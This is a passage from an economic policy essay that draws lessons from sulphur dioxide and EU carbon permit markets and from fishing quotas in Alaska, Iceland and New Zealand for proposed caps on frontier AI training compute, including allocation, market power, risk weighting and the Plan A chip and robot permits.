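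Emissions are the same in every row. When A uses a free permit, it gives up the €60 it could have sold the permit for, so using a free permit costs as much as using one bought at auction. The economist David Montgomery, building on Coase, worked out this independence result in 1972. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) explains that the result appeals to politicians because a government can hand out free permits in whatever way wins the most support without raising emissions or the cost of cutting them.

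If the result held for training rights, the choice of allocation method would affect only who got the money, much as it did when lottery winners resold their phone licences.

### When the first allocation matters

The independence result assumes that trading is cheap. Suppose buyers pay a broker €10 per permit on top of the price. If A and B start with 60 permits each, B buys from A until B's last tonne costs €10 more to cut than A's, and A emits 42.5 tonnes. If B starts with all 120 permits, A has to buy, and it emits 37.5 tonnes. The fee leads the seller to keep more of its permits, so each company's emissions depend partly on the initial allocation.

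Zaklan (2023), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, tested for this effect among European power producers, using a rule change that took away free permits. The producers that lost them bought more permits, and emissions did not appear to depend on the allocation, either overall or among larger emitters. Small emitters seemed to respond, perhaps because trading was costly for them, but they produced too little of the total to affect the overall result. Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024), in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, generally agreed with the overall finding, but the effect on small emitters disappeared in most of their checks. When they changed the definition of which companies had lost permits, most of the estimates switched sign. The evidence therefore favours the view that emissions do not depend on how permits are allocated, but does not prove it.

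Intermediaries probably help keep trading costs low. Over 10,000 installations need European permits, but only 47 companies bid at auction in 2025. ESMA explains that many polluters lack the expertise or buy too rarely to bid for themselves. Frontier developers would have no such difficulty, since a few thousand euros in brokerage is trivial compared with the cost of a training run.

Market power would be a bigger problem for them. Suppose A receives all 120 permits and B cannot buy from anyone else. If A sells s permits, its profit is

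3(100 − s)s − (s − 20)²/2

The first part is what B pays, and the second is what A spends on cutting its own emissions to free up the permits. A's profit is highest when it sells about 46 permits instead of 80. The price rises from €60 to €163, and the total cost of the cuts almost doubles, to about €4,750. The initial allocation now affects who emits, because A gains by holding permits back.

This example leaves out competition between A and B for customers. If they sold similar products, A would have another reason to keep permits from B, the foreclosure value described earlier. Carbon markets offer little evidence on how serious this would be. ESMA found no significant problems with the integrity of the European market in 2025, but carbon markets have thousands of participants from many industries, while a market for training rights might have five large buyers, all of them rivals.

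The independence result also fails if a company's future free permits depend on what it does now. Suppose a company gets half a permit next year for every tonne it emits this year. If permits cost €60, each tonne effectively costs the company €30. Under a similar rule for training rights, developers would have reason to use their whole allowance every year, even on runs of little value, to protect their share of the next allocation.

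Other regulations can also interfere with permit trading. Schmalensee and Stavins report that the cost of cutting one more ton of sulphur dioxide varied considerably between American power plants in the first two years of trading, whereas in an ideal market it would have been equal. Companies knew little about each other's costs, and state regulators distorted some of their decisions by controlling electricity prices, so a power company could not simply choose the cheapest way to comply and keep the savings.

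### Sulphur dioxide permits in the United States

Congress set up the American programme in 1990 to reduce acid rain, which comes largely from the sulphur dioxide that coal-fired power plants emit. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered the 263 most polluting generating units. The second, from 2000, covered about 3,200 units and capped their emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level.

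The government gave away almost all the permits, using a formula based on how much fuel each plant had burned in the 1980s. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held back a small share for an annual auction, but returned the proceeds to the power companies. Schmalensee and Stavins say the companies and their customers' representatives would have strongly opposed a full auction. Members of Congress also valued being able to direct free permits to particular places. State regulators set electricity prices according to the companies' costs, so officials expected the free permits to lower customers' bills.

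Emissions from power plants fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while electricity generation from coal rose by 25%. Emissions reached the long-term target in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million tons by 2010. Studies estimate the savings from trading at 15% to 90%, compared with rules specifying how each plant must cut its emissions. The range is wide because the studies cover different years and compare trading with different alternatives.

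Permit trading caused only part of the reduction. Railway deregulation had made it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power plants in the Midwest. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the cuts in the early years to this change. The cheaper coal would also have reduced the cost of other kinds of regulation, though a rule requiring every plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust, might have kept companies from using it.

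Compliance was nearly 100%. Monitors in the plants measured emissions continuously, and the fine for each ton without a permit was $2,000, far more than permits cost for most of the programme. In the terms used for Sweden's broken coverage promises, the penalty was almost certain and larger than the gain from cheating. A training cap would need equally reliable measurement of compute and much larger fines, because a fine of a few million dollars would not deter a developer that expected an extra training run to bring in billions.

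### Surplus permits and windfall profits in Europe

The EU opened its carbon market in 2005 and gave away nearly all the permits for the first three years. National governments decided how many to issue before audited emissions figures existed. They had to rely partly on estimates from companies, which had reason to overstate their emissions because they expected free permits. In 2006 the first audited figures showed that companies held more permits than they needed, and the price fell by more than half within weeks. It then sank almost to zero, because nobody could carry the permits over into the next trading period, which began in 2008.

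A government that based a training cap on developers' forecasts could make the same mistake. If the cap matched a forecast of fivefold growth in compute but compute grew only threefold, 40% of the rights would be surplus. The cap would not restrain anyone, and an auction without a reserve price would raise almost nothing.

Even while permits were expensive, power companies that received them for free did well. They raised electricity prices to reflect the market value of the permits, because burning a permit meant giving up the chance to sell it. If a company's sales stay the same, its profit on each megawatt-hour of electricity changes by

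p × e × (θ + g − 1)

where p is the permit price, e the tonnes emitted per megawatt-hour, θ the share of the permit cost that customers pay, and g the share of its permits that the company receives free. Suppose permits cost €20, a coal plant emits one tonne per megawatt-hour, and customers pay 80% of the permit cost. With 95% of its permits free, the company gains €15 per megawatt-hour. If it has to buy them all, it loses €4. Giving it 20% of its permits would leave it no worse off than before, so everything above that is a windfall.

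Customers pay the same whether firms buy their permits or get them free. Binmore and Klemperer argue that licence fees don't raise phone prices, and by the same reasoning free licences don't lower them. A developer that got its training rights free would still charge whatever customers would pay for its models, and a cap that kept competing models off the market would let it charge more. In the American programme, regulators could pass the benefit of free permits on to customers because they set electricity prices, but no regulator sets the price of AI models.

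Since 2013 the EU has made most power producers buy their permits. Other industries still get many of theirs free, to reduce the risk of carbon leakage, in which factories move to countries where they can pollute without paying. Governments will auction up to 57% of general permits between 2021 and 2030, according to the European Commission's *The EU Emission Trading System*. In 2026, a charge on the carbon content of imports began to replace free permits for steel, cement and several other industries. But a reform that the EU proposed in July 2026, under pressure from industry, would let companies keep free permits for longer, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026).

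AI developers would surely argue similarly that without free rights they would train their models abroad. But free permits only discourage a company from leaving if it loses them when it goes. Otherwise, it can move its factory and sell the permits. A government that tied free training rights to domestic activity would therefore be rewarding developers for training more at home, even though a cap is meant to limit training.

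In 2025, EU governments auctioned 589 million permits for €43.2 billion and gave away another 492 million. At the year's average price of €74, the free permits were worth about €36 billion. The public collected a little over half of the permits' total value, more than 20 years after the market's first free allocation. The Commission puts auction revenue up to mid-2025 at over €245 billion. National governments, which received most of the 2024 revenue, must spend their share on climate and energy measures, apart from some aid to industries that use a lot of electricity.

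By the end of 2024, emissions from electricity, heat and manufacturing were 50% below their 2005 level. The Commission says the carbon market helped to drive this decline, but other causes contributed too, such as subsidies for wind and solar power and lower output in some industries. Emissions covered by the market fell by about another 2% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell in 2025, but nine countries lagged behind* (2026).

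### Correcting a cap that turns out wrong

The EU now manages surpluses through the market stability reserve. Each year the Commission publishes the number of unused permits in circulation, which was about 1.02 billion for 2025. If the number is above a set threshold, governments auction fewer permits and put the rest into the reserve. If it is very low, they release some from the reserve. Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled permits when the reserve grows too large, over 3 billion so far. In October 2026, negotiators agreed to raise the threshold for cancellation from 400 million to 700 million permits, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026).

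The reserve responds to the number of unused permits and doesn't set a minimum price. Prices can still change quickly, especially when companies expect the rules to change. The price of a permit fell from €90 in January 2026 to €64 in March, shortly before the EU reviewed the system and while conflicts in the Middle East were pushing up energy prices.

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power plants in the north-eastern United States, uses a simpler method. Its member states have auctioned most of their permits since 2008. Every three months, bidders submit sealed bids, and all the winners pay the same price, set where demand matches the number of permits on offer. The states will not sell below a reserve price.

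Suppose demand for electricity falls, so that companies A and B would emit only 55 tonnes each without a cap. They need 110 permits and the government is offering 120, so the price falls to zero. With a reserve price of €15, A finds it worthwhile to cut 15 tonnes and B to cut 5. They buy 90 permits, and 30 go unsold. The reserve price raises revenue and tightens the cap, which the government had set too high.

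In the north-eastern US states, emissions also fell well below the original cap, and from 2010 to 2012 permits sold only at the reserve price and many went unsold. The European price had collapsed in similar circumstances, but the reserve price kept the American price from falling to zero until the states cut the cap by almost half. A reserve price on training rights would likewise support their price until the regulator could correct an oversupply.

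The initiative also stops any bidder, or group of linked bidders, from buying more than a quarter of the permits in one auction. If the five developers compared earlier bought permits in proportion to their compute, this limit would affect only OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It would also need to cover later trades, or a developer could buy a quarter of the permits at auction and more from a bank the next day. Fishing quotas show how far trading can concentrate ownership.

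### Equal tonnes and unequal training runs

A tonne of carbon dioxide mixes into the atmosphere and does the same damage whoever emits it. A carbon regulator therefore doesn't need to consider whether a permit holder, such as a cement company, is responsible or well run, as long as every polluter has enough permits to cover its emissions.

Compute does not meet this equal-harm condition. One developer might use 10^26 FLOP to train a well-guarded model for weather forecasting, while another might use the same amount on a model that is good at designing viruses and easy to steal. If developer i uses cᵢ units of compute and each unit carries a risk of rᵢ, total risk is

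r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + …

A cap on training compute fixes only the total amount used. Suppose one developer's risk is 1 per unit of compute and another's is 5. If the first sells permits for two units to the second, total compute stays the same but total risk rises by 8. Trading lowers the cost of meeting a carbon cap without making the cap less effective, but it can make a training cap less effective.

Even the formula above is too simple, because the size of each run matters as well as the total compute. Ten runs of 10^26 FLOP use the same number of permits as one run of 10^27, but the single large run would probably produce a more capable model, and perhaps a more dangerous one. Carbon permits don't have this problem, because ten small power stations warm the climate as much as one large one with the same total emissions.

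Saving permits for later use, known as banking, is also riskier with compute than with emissions. American power companies banked sulphur dioxide permits by cutting emissions early, which Schmalensee and Stavins count among the programme's successes. A developer that banked its training rights for three years could use them all in one run three times as large as the government intended for any year. Rights that expire would prevent this, but Europe's first permits became worthless because there were too many of them as they neared expiry.

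Sulphur dioxide is a better comparison for AI than carbon, because the damage it does depends on where it comes from. A ton that drifts over a city harms more people than one that drifts out to sea. Permit trading created no significant local hot spots of dangerous pollution, although some people had feared before the programme began that plants in a few areas would buy up permits and cause them. But this result depended on which plants could cut emissions cheaply. If the most harmful plants had also been the most expensive to clean up, trading would have moved pollution towards them. Trading permits for frontier training could similarly shift them towards the riskiest runs if those runs are also the most profitable.

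One remedy is a trading ratio, which requires polluters to hand in more permits per ton where their emissions do more damage. Suppose a ton from one plant does $6,000 of damage and a ton from another does $2,000. If the first plant needs three permits per ton and the second needs one, a trade between them leaves total damage unchanged. Schmalensee and Stavins cite work by Muller and Mendelsohn (2009) suggesting that ratios based on damage could have made the programme better for society. The equivalent for training would be a risk multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits a run needs according to its assessed risk.

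Setting good ratios requires good estimates of harm. Congress created the programme to protect forests and lakes, and some studies at the time projected benefits about equal to its costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefits came from people breathing fewer fine sulphate particles, a health effect that the programme's designers had not anticipated. Ratios set in 1990 would probably have protected lakes at the expense of people in cities. Scientists had been measuring air pollution for decades by then, whereas regulators would have to set multipliers for AI models before those models existed.

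The 1990 law also gave the EPA no power to tighten the cap in response to new health evidence. In 2005 the agency tried to tighten it under another part of the Clean Air Act, by requiring plants in certain states to hand in two extra permits for every ton. The Act requires each state to prevent emissions that stop other states from meeting air quality standards, and North Carolina and others sued on the grounds that unlimited trading between states could not ensure this. The D.C. Circuit agreed in 2008 and struck down the rule. The price of a permit fell from $315 to $115 that day. The EPA's replacement rule gave each state its own cap and allowed little trade between them. At the agency's 2012 auction, permits sold for 56 cents.

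A law on frontier training could contain the same conflict. If it required every run to meet a safety standard and also let developers trade permits freely, a court might have to decide which provision took precedence, and permits that developers had bought for billions could lose most of their value in a day.

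## Fishing quotas: free shares, trading and a few auctions

Many fisheries began with a limit on the total catch but no individual shares, unlike carbon markets, which used permits to divide their cap among polluters from the start. These fisheries show what happens when a government limits the total and leaves users to compete for it. Some governments later split the catch limit into tradable shares and gave most of them to boat owners for free.

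### The race to fish

To protect a fish stock, a regulator can set a total catch for the year and close the season once boats have landed it. Suppose the limit is 5,000 tonnes and 100 boats each catch 10 tonnes a day. The season then lasts five days, and a captain who stays in port for one stormy day loses about a fifth of their annual catch to the other boats. If another 100 boats join, the season lasts two and a half days and a captain who misses a day loses about two-fifths.

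Economists call this competition the race to fish. Owners also race by building more powerful boats. Suppose the catch is worth V in total, each boat's part of it is proportional to its fishing power kᵢ, and a unit of power costs c. An owner's profit is

(kᵢ ÷ K) × V − c × kᵢ

where K is the power of the whole fleet. If n identical owners each choose the most profitable kᵢ, together they spend

V × (n − 1) ÷ n

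Two owners spend half the value of the catch between them on fishing power, and 100 owners spend 99%, although the fleet lands the same amount of fish either way. Applicants for free phone licences wasted money on paperwork for the same reason.

*A Safer Catch?* (Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan, 2022) describes how regulators tried to stop this by limiting the number of boats, then their length, horsepower, gear and even crews. Owners invested in whatever the rules didn't limit. Crews also worked around the clock, overloaded their boats and put off maintenance until the season closed.

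Alaska's halibut fishery is the best-known case. In the last years before individual quotas, boats landed the whole limit of about 43 million pounds in a season of only a few days, according to *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program* by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF). EDF campaigns for quotas, but a report by CFEC, Alaska's state licensing commission for fisheries, gives a similar account and adds that short openings in bad weather sometimes endangered small boats.

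If a government set a training cap and let developers draw on it first come, first served, they would race in the same way. Each developer would want to start its run before the others used up the total.

### Individual quotas and longer seasons

An individual transferable quota gives its owner a share of each year's catch limit. The owner of 1% of a 5,000-tonne limit may catch 50 tonnes at any time in the season, or lease that right to someone else. An owner who waits out a storm can therefore still catch the full 50 tonnes later.

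Alaska introduced individual quotas for halibut in 1995. The season that year lasted 246 days, from 15 March to 15 November, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024). In 2025 it ran from 20 March to 7 December. Under the quotas, buyers could get fresh halibut for most of the year. Processors had previously frozen most of the catch because it all arrived at once.

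Such quotas have also slowed the race to fish for species other than halibut. *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) examined 39 American fisheries, and Smith told Mongabay (2017) that the results were the first broad, systematic evidence of this effect. In some fisheries with several species, though, crews caught the less valuable species faster to leave more time for the others.

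In *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016) found that crews in a West Coast sablefish fishery fished on very windy days 79% less often after the change to quotas. The rate of safety incidents reported by the Coast Guard there fell by 87%, according to NOAA Fisheries. The 87% figure is a simple before-and-after comparison, so better training and equipment may explain part of the fall.

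Pfeiffer and colleagues later used daily records from eight fisheries. Where they could, they compared each one with a similar fishery that had kept its old rules.

| Fishery | Days open, before and after | Boats, before and after | Change in rate of fishing on very windy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast sablefish | 8 → 214 | 152 → 91 | About −40% |
| Alaska snow and tanner crab | 16 → 229 | 188 → 72 | About −44% |
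| Alaska red king crab | 5 → 93 | 243 → 70 | No clear change |
| Gulf of Mexico red snapper | 99 → 365 | 240 → 232 | About −35%, with grouper |
| Gulf of Mexico grouper and tilefish | 365 → 365 | 550 → 324 | About −35%, with snapper |
| Atlantic scallops (small boats) | 365 → 365 | 285 → 128 | About −24% |
| Pacific whiting | 161 → 199 | 34 → 23 | No clear change |
| West Coast groundfish trawl | 365 → 365 | 114 → 77 | Over +50% |

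The estimate for sablefish is about half the earlier one. The crab figures are weaker than most of the others, because no comparable fishery existed. The sablefish fishery also provided something close to an experiment. Congress had banned new quota programmes in 1996, so regulators gave each boat an individual limit but kept the main season too short for the fleet to catch it all. The limits therefore did not legally count as quotas. Later in the year, regulators held a second season that gave each boat a small guaranteed amount and plenty of time to catch it. The same boats fished under both sets of rules in the same years. In the second season, they went out on windy days about 70% less often than before.

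The study also estimated how much extra revenue would persuade a captain to sail on a windy day. For scallop boats, the figure was about $2,300 before quotas. It fell to $1,500 during a two-year transition, when regulators divided the year into quarters and stopped fishing for the rest of each quarter once the fleet reached a shared limit. After quotas began, it rose to $6,000.

The three fisheries where safety did not improve are the most useful for thinking about AI. Whiting boats had secure shares, but many of them had to leave for Alaska in time for the pollock season. King crab crews wanted to finish before they started on snow crab. The groundfish fleet had never raced, because two-monthly catch limits on each boat spread the fishing over the year. Most of its boats also fished for Dungeness crab, shrimp or salmon, where they had no secure shares. Once they could catch groundfish at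 any time, they fitted it around the fisheries where they still had to compete, and apparently took more risks with the weather.

A cap on final training runs could have a similar effect. Developers with guaranteed training rights would have less reason to hurry those runs, but they could race harder to buy chips, hire researchers and run uncapped experiments, which already take most of their research compute. They might then leave less time for the capped runs and their safety tests.

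### Whether quotas saved the fish

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, asked whether quotas also protected fish stocks. They assembled catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had adopted individual transferable quotas or a close variant. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by this definition, and the rate among those with quotas was about half the rate among the rest.

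This comparison could mislead if governments had introduced quotas mainly where fish were already plentiful. Costello and colleagues therefore matched the quota fisheries with others in the same ecosystem, or with the same or related species. A gap of about 7 percentage points remained with either match, but some of it could still reflect healthier fisheries adopting quotas. Their evidence that quotas helped is that the gap widened over time. Each year under quotas reduced the chance of collapse by about half a percentage point, which roughly offset the yearly rise seen in other fisheries and so halted the decline. They estimated that if every fishery had switched in 1970, only 9% would have collapsed by 2003.

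The catch figures are an imperfect measure because a catch can fall when fish are scarce or when a regulator cuts the limit to let them recover. Costello and colleagues would have preferred data on fish populations, but no worldwide records existed. They think their measure exaggerates the number of collapses and understates the benefits of quotas. They also warn against treating the results as a blanket endorsement of quotas.

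A more serious problem is that a fishery with individual quotas also has a scientific limit on its total catch, and usually a government able to enforce it, while many of the other fisheries had no effective limit. The study therefore cannot fully separate the effect of dividing a catch limit into individual quotas from the effect of having a limit. This matters for AI because most of the protection a training cap provides would have to come from the cap itself, rather than from how rights under it are allocated.

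Costello and colleagues argue that quotas also give owners a reason to look after the stock, because their shares become more valuable as the fish recover. Training rights would not work this way, because most of the harm from a cap that was too loose would fall on people other than the owners, although owners would gain from a tight cap if it kept out competitors.

### Who received the free shares

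Governments usually based the first shares on how much each boat had caught in earlier years. In the Atlantic scallop fishery, boats without the main type of permit could fish with few restrictions, and the number doing so rose from 240 in 2002 to nearly 600 in 2006. Pfeiffer and colleagues attribute the growth to owners trying to qualify for quota before the government closed the fishery to them. Regulators responded by setting a control date in 2004, and boats that entered after it could not count on getting a share. Most of the boats that arrived between then and 2007 received no share.

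A control date would work for training rights only if the government announced it without warning or chose a date already in the past. But in a fast-growing industry, an old date can exclude major developers. A date at the end of 2022 would have left out xAI, now one of the five leading developers, because the company did not yet exist.

Regulators can also allocate shares on grounds other than past catch. When they divided the Alaskan crab fishery in 2005, they gave shares to processing companies as well as boats, and about 11% of the catch limit went to community groups in western Alaska. In AI, companies that rent out data centres could claim rights alongside developers, arguing that they had built the industry too.

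New Zealand made two mistakes when it introduced national quotas in 1986. First, it left out many part-time fishermen, including many Māori, whose fishing rights an 1840 treaty had guaranteed. After years of litigation, the government settled in 1992 by paying for half of Sealord, the country's largest fishing company, and promising Māori a fifth of the quota for any species added to the system later. Second, it defined quotas as fixed numbers of tonnes, so it had to buy quota back whenever it wanted to lower a catch limit. This became too expensive when scientists called for large cuts in the catch of orange roughy, a slow-growing deep-sea fish, and in 1990 the government changed quotas into percentages of the catch limit. If training rights were percentages of a cap, a regulator could likewise lower the cap without paying every holder.

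### Concentration and holding limits

The table of American fisheries shows how quickly fleets can shrink. It can take less than five years, because an owner can put two boats' quota on one boat and save the cost of running the other. Shrinking the fleet was part of the purpose, since the race to fish had produced far too many boats. But the same trades can also concentrate ownership, which governments have tried to prevent by limiting how much quota one owner can hold.

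If no owner may hold more than h% of the quota, the standard concentration index cannot exceed 100 × h. The scallop programme has a limit of 5%, so its index cannot exceed 500. Iceland capped each company at 12% of the country's total quota by value, which allows an index of up to 1,200. New Zealand allows 35% or 45% for many species, so three companies could own all the quota for one of those species.

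Owners have found ways around these limits. Icelandic law added two companies' holdings together only when one controlled the other, which usually meant owning a majority of it. A company could therefore own a large minority stake in a rival without the rival's quota counting towards its own 12%. By the early 2020s, the ten largest companies held more than half of Iceland's quota. New Zealand's limits apply to owning quota, but since 2001 companies have been able to buy one year's catch rights from quota owners, so a company at its limit can still catch more fish.

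A limit on training rights would need to count rented rights, minority stakes and deals in which one developer trains a model for another. It would also have to be much looser than the scallop limit. A boat can be profitable with a tiny fraction of the catch, but if a competitive training run needed a fifth of the training cap, a limit below 20% would prevent anyone from attempting one.

### The case against Iceland

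Iceland's quotas began in 1984, when the government divided the cod catch among boats according to their catches over the previous three years. A 1990 law made the shares fully tradable. The fish remained the nation's common property, but a fisherman without quota had to buy or rent it from owners who had often received it for free.

Two fishermen, Erlingur Sveinn Haraldsson and Örn Snævar Sveinsson, applied for quota and were refused, then went fishing without it and told the authorities. An Icelandic court fined them. They complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears individuals' complaints under a treaty on civil and political rights. In October 2007 the committee found that Iceland had discriminated against them. A majority accepted that the country needed to limit fishing, but did not accept that people who happened to be fishing in the early 1980s should keep a permanent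 privilege. The committee recommended compensation and a review of the fisheries system (Human Rights Committee, 2008).

The committee cannot force a government to comply, and Iceland kept its quotas. Inter Press Service quoted an Icelandic commentator who expected chaos in the quota system if the country's Supreme Court reopened the case and acquitted the two men. By then companies had been buying, selling and borrowing against quota for many years.

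An AI company could not bring the same complaint, because the committee hears only individuals. But national courts apply similar principles to companies, and a newcomer could argue that giving incumbents permanent free shares of the training cap discriminated against it. The government would have a stronger defence if the free shares expired after a few years.

### Charging for shares that were once free

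Iceland has found it slightly easier to charge for quota than to take it back. Boat owners pay a fee on every kilogram they land. According to Ísland.is' *Fisheries resource rent*, the money covers the cost of managing the fisheries and gives the nation a share of the profits. A left-wing government raised the fee sharply in 2012, and the next government cut it a year later.

Iceland's parliament, the Alþingi, last raised the fishing fee in 2025. The fee depends on the estimated profit from each species, and therefore on the price of the fish. Many Icelandic companies own both boats and processing plants, so they sell the fish to themselves and have reason to report a low price. Under the 2025 law, *Lög um breytingu á lögum um veiðigjald, nr. 145/2018*, the tax authority instead uses Norwegian prices for herring, mackerel and blue whiting, and prices from Icelandic fish markets for cod and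 haddock. For these five species, owners pay 85% of the resulting fee in 2026 and 95% in 2027.

This made a large difference to the official rates. Under *Auglýsing um veiðigjald 2024* (2023), the fee was 26.66 krónur per kilogram of cod and 1.79 for mackerel. For 2026, Atvinnuvegaráðuneytið's *Auglýsing um veiðigjald 2026* (2025) sets 50.79 for cod and 26.17 for mackerel, which makes the mackerel fee almost 15 times as high as in 2024. The cod fee is still only about 11% of the average price of 447.72 krónur in the Directorate of Fisheries' *Calculation of average price of the fisheries resource rent* (2025).

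A fee on training rights would have the same problem if it depended on reported profits. A developer that owns its data centres and uses its models in its own products could report the profit in a part of the business that didn't pay the fee.

The opposition in Iceland's parliament fought the bill for 160 hours and made about 3,300 speeches, according to FiskerForum. The speaker ended the debate with a rule last used in 1959. WeAreAquaculture's *Iceland passes new fishing fee law within a divided country* reports that the opposition voted against the law as a bloc, and that the industry association accused the government of harming hundreds of companies and thousands of livelihoods.

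The price of quota explains much of this resistance. Suppose the right to catch a kilogram of cod every year earns its owner 100 krónur a year. If investors want a return of 8%, the right sells for

100 ÷ 0.08 = 1,250 krónur

A new fee of 50 krónur a year halves the price to 625. An owner who received the quota free in 1984 and sold it before the fee keeps the full 1,250. The buyer bears the loss, may have borrowed the money, and can fairly say that someone else got the windfall. With every sale, more of the quota belongs to people who paid for it, so the case for charging becomes harder to make.

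The gains from a fee are also shared among the whole population. The ministry expected the 2025 law to raise an extra 8 to 10 billion krónur a year, according to FiskerForum. That is about 20,000 to 26,000 krónur (less than $250) for each of Iceland's roughly 390,000 people. A company with a tenth of the quota would pay up to a billion krónur more a year, so it has far more reason to lobby against the fee than any one citizen has to lobby for it.

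Training rights would probably be worth far more than Icelandic cod quotas, and a few companies would own nearly all of them. A government that gave the rights away and planned to charge for them later would have to confront those companies after they had borrowed against the rights. If the first law set the fee and the expiry date, the rights would trade at a lower price from the beginning because buyers would account for both.

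### The few attempts to auction quota

Some governments have tried auctions instead, usually for a small part of the catch. Estonia auctioned a tenth of its quotas from 2001 to 2003. Russia held large auctions in the same years, then returned to awarding quotas based on past catches. In 2019 it auctioned half of its crab quota and required buyers to order new boats from Russian shipyards. Chile has auctioned quotas in some smaller fisheries since the 1990s.

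The Faroe Islands began auctioning some of their mackerel, herring and blue whiting in 2016, and a reform in force from 2018 made auctions a regular part of the system. A new coalition abolished the auctions after the 2019 election, but the government still charges for the fish. *Kunngerð um veiðigjald á makreli, sild og svartkjafti* (2026) sets a fee of 7.73 kroner per kilogram of mackerel from August 2026, roughly five times Iceland's rate for that year. The two fees are based on prices from different periods, so part of the gap may reflect a rise in the price of mackerel.

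In all these countries, boats were already fishing when the auctions began. Their owners had to bid for something they were used to getting free, whereas an American phone company in 1994 was bidding for new frequencies. Leading AI developers would be in a similar position to the boat owners under a training cap, because they already train models without needing permission.

If the government auctioned a tenth of the rights and allocated the rest without bidding, it could use the auction price to set a fee for those, but this would give developers a reason to bid low. If the fee were half the auction price, each extra dollar in that price would cost the industry an average of 55 cents per right across the whole cap, with 10 cents coming from auction payments and 45 cents from fees. A few large developers could easily see that they would all gain from a low price.

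### Secure shares when being first matters

A kilogram of halibut is worth about the same whichever boat lands its catch first, so a secure share took away most of the reason to hurry. A new AI model, however, may be worth much more if it is ahead of its rivals, because customers want the best model and the developer can use it to build the next one.

Suppose a developer is considering a three-month delay for safety tests. The delay costs it

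L + Δ × W

where L is what it loses if others use up the training cap in the meantime, Δ is the fall in its chance of finishing first, and W is the extra profit from being first. With a first-come, first-served cap, L might be $5 billion. If the delay cuts the chance of finishing first by 10 percentage points and first place is worth an extra $30 billion, the second part is $3 billion. A secure share reduces the cost of waiting from $8 billion to $3 billion. If the tests would save the developer an expected $4 billion in accidents and lawsuits, it now waits. If being first were worth $60 billion, the delay would still cost $6 billion and the developer would go ahead without the tests.

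Secure shares could therefore help a good deal without ending the race. They might also make being in the lead less valuable, since the leader could not expand its next training run beyond its share unless someone sold it more rights. Unrestricted trading would weaken this effect.

Captains also bear more of the risk they take than AI developers do. A captain who sails into a storm may drown along with the crew, so most captains already want to wait, and quotas let them do so without losing their share of the catch. A developer that skips a safety test puts mostly other people at risk, so even with plenty of time, it may spend less of it on safety than the public would want.

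Pfeiffer and colleagues conclude that the safety gains came mainly from flexibility, and that secure ownership is only one way to provide it. This matters for training rights that expire. If a right ended on 31 December and a test gave an alarming result in November, the developer could lose the right by stopping to investigate. A rule that extended the right by the length of any safety pause would remove the pressure to keep training, provided an inspector confirmed that the developer had stopped.

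## Proposals to sell or trade a capped amount of AI compute

Three proposals from 2026 would apply cap-and-trade to AI. The most ambitious, the Plan A policy package in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Larsen and colleagues), would limit how fast countries may add chips and robots. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi) would limit the electricity that companies use to run finished models. Only Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* would cap training directly. It would require permits for the largest training runs, and safer developers would need fewer of them.

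| | Plan A | Risk-weighted permits | AI Cap-and-Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cap limits | Growth in chips and robots | Compute for high-stakes training runs | Electricity for running models |
| Who gets the rights first | Highest bidders | Auction winners | Large users of compute, free |
| Can holders trade? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and save them for later years |
| Who checks safety | National regulators, with foreign inspectors | Independent evaluators and auditors | Nobody |
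| Where the money goes | Mostly to citizens | Audits and safety work in countries that lack them | Companies with spare allowances |

### Plan A's permits for chips and robots

Plan A is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes the first steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, according to *AI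 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan.

In the scenario, the permits matter most once AI and robots do much of the economy's work. Countries confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and let their production of chips and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. Governments auction permits to build this hardware, and buyers may resell them freely. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots, plus chips equivalent to 5 billion H100s. The chips would provide about 800 times the compute that the five leading developers used in December 2025, so the cap would limit the growth of an automated economy without making compute scarce by today's standards.

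A robot permit costs about $200,000 in the scenario. Such a price could arise if, for example, a robot costs $50,000 to build and will earn $250,000 over its life. Companies would then bid up to $200,000 for permission to build it, and if enough of them competed, the government would collect 80% of the robot's earnings.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare the permits to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. They expect permits to be harder to evade than a tax, because companies pay before they build anything and so have no profit to hide yet. Iceland's fishing companies, by contrast, could lower their fees by selling fish to themselves at a low price. Growiec and colleagues also note that the companies would still own the robots. The permits would therefore spread the income from automation but leave its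 ownership concentrated.

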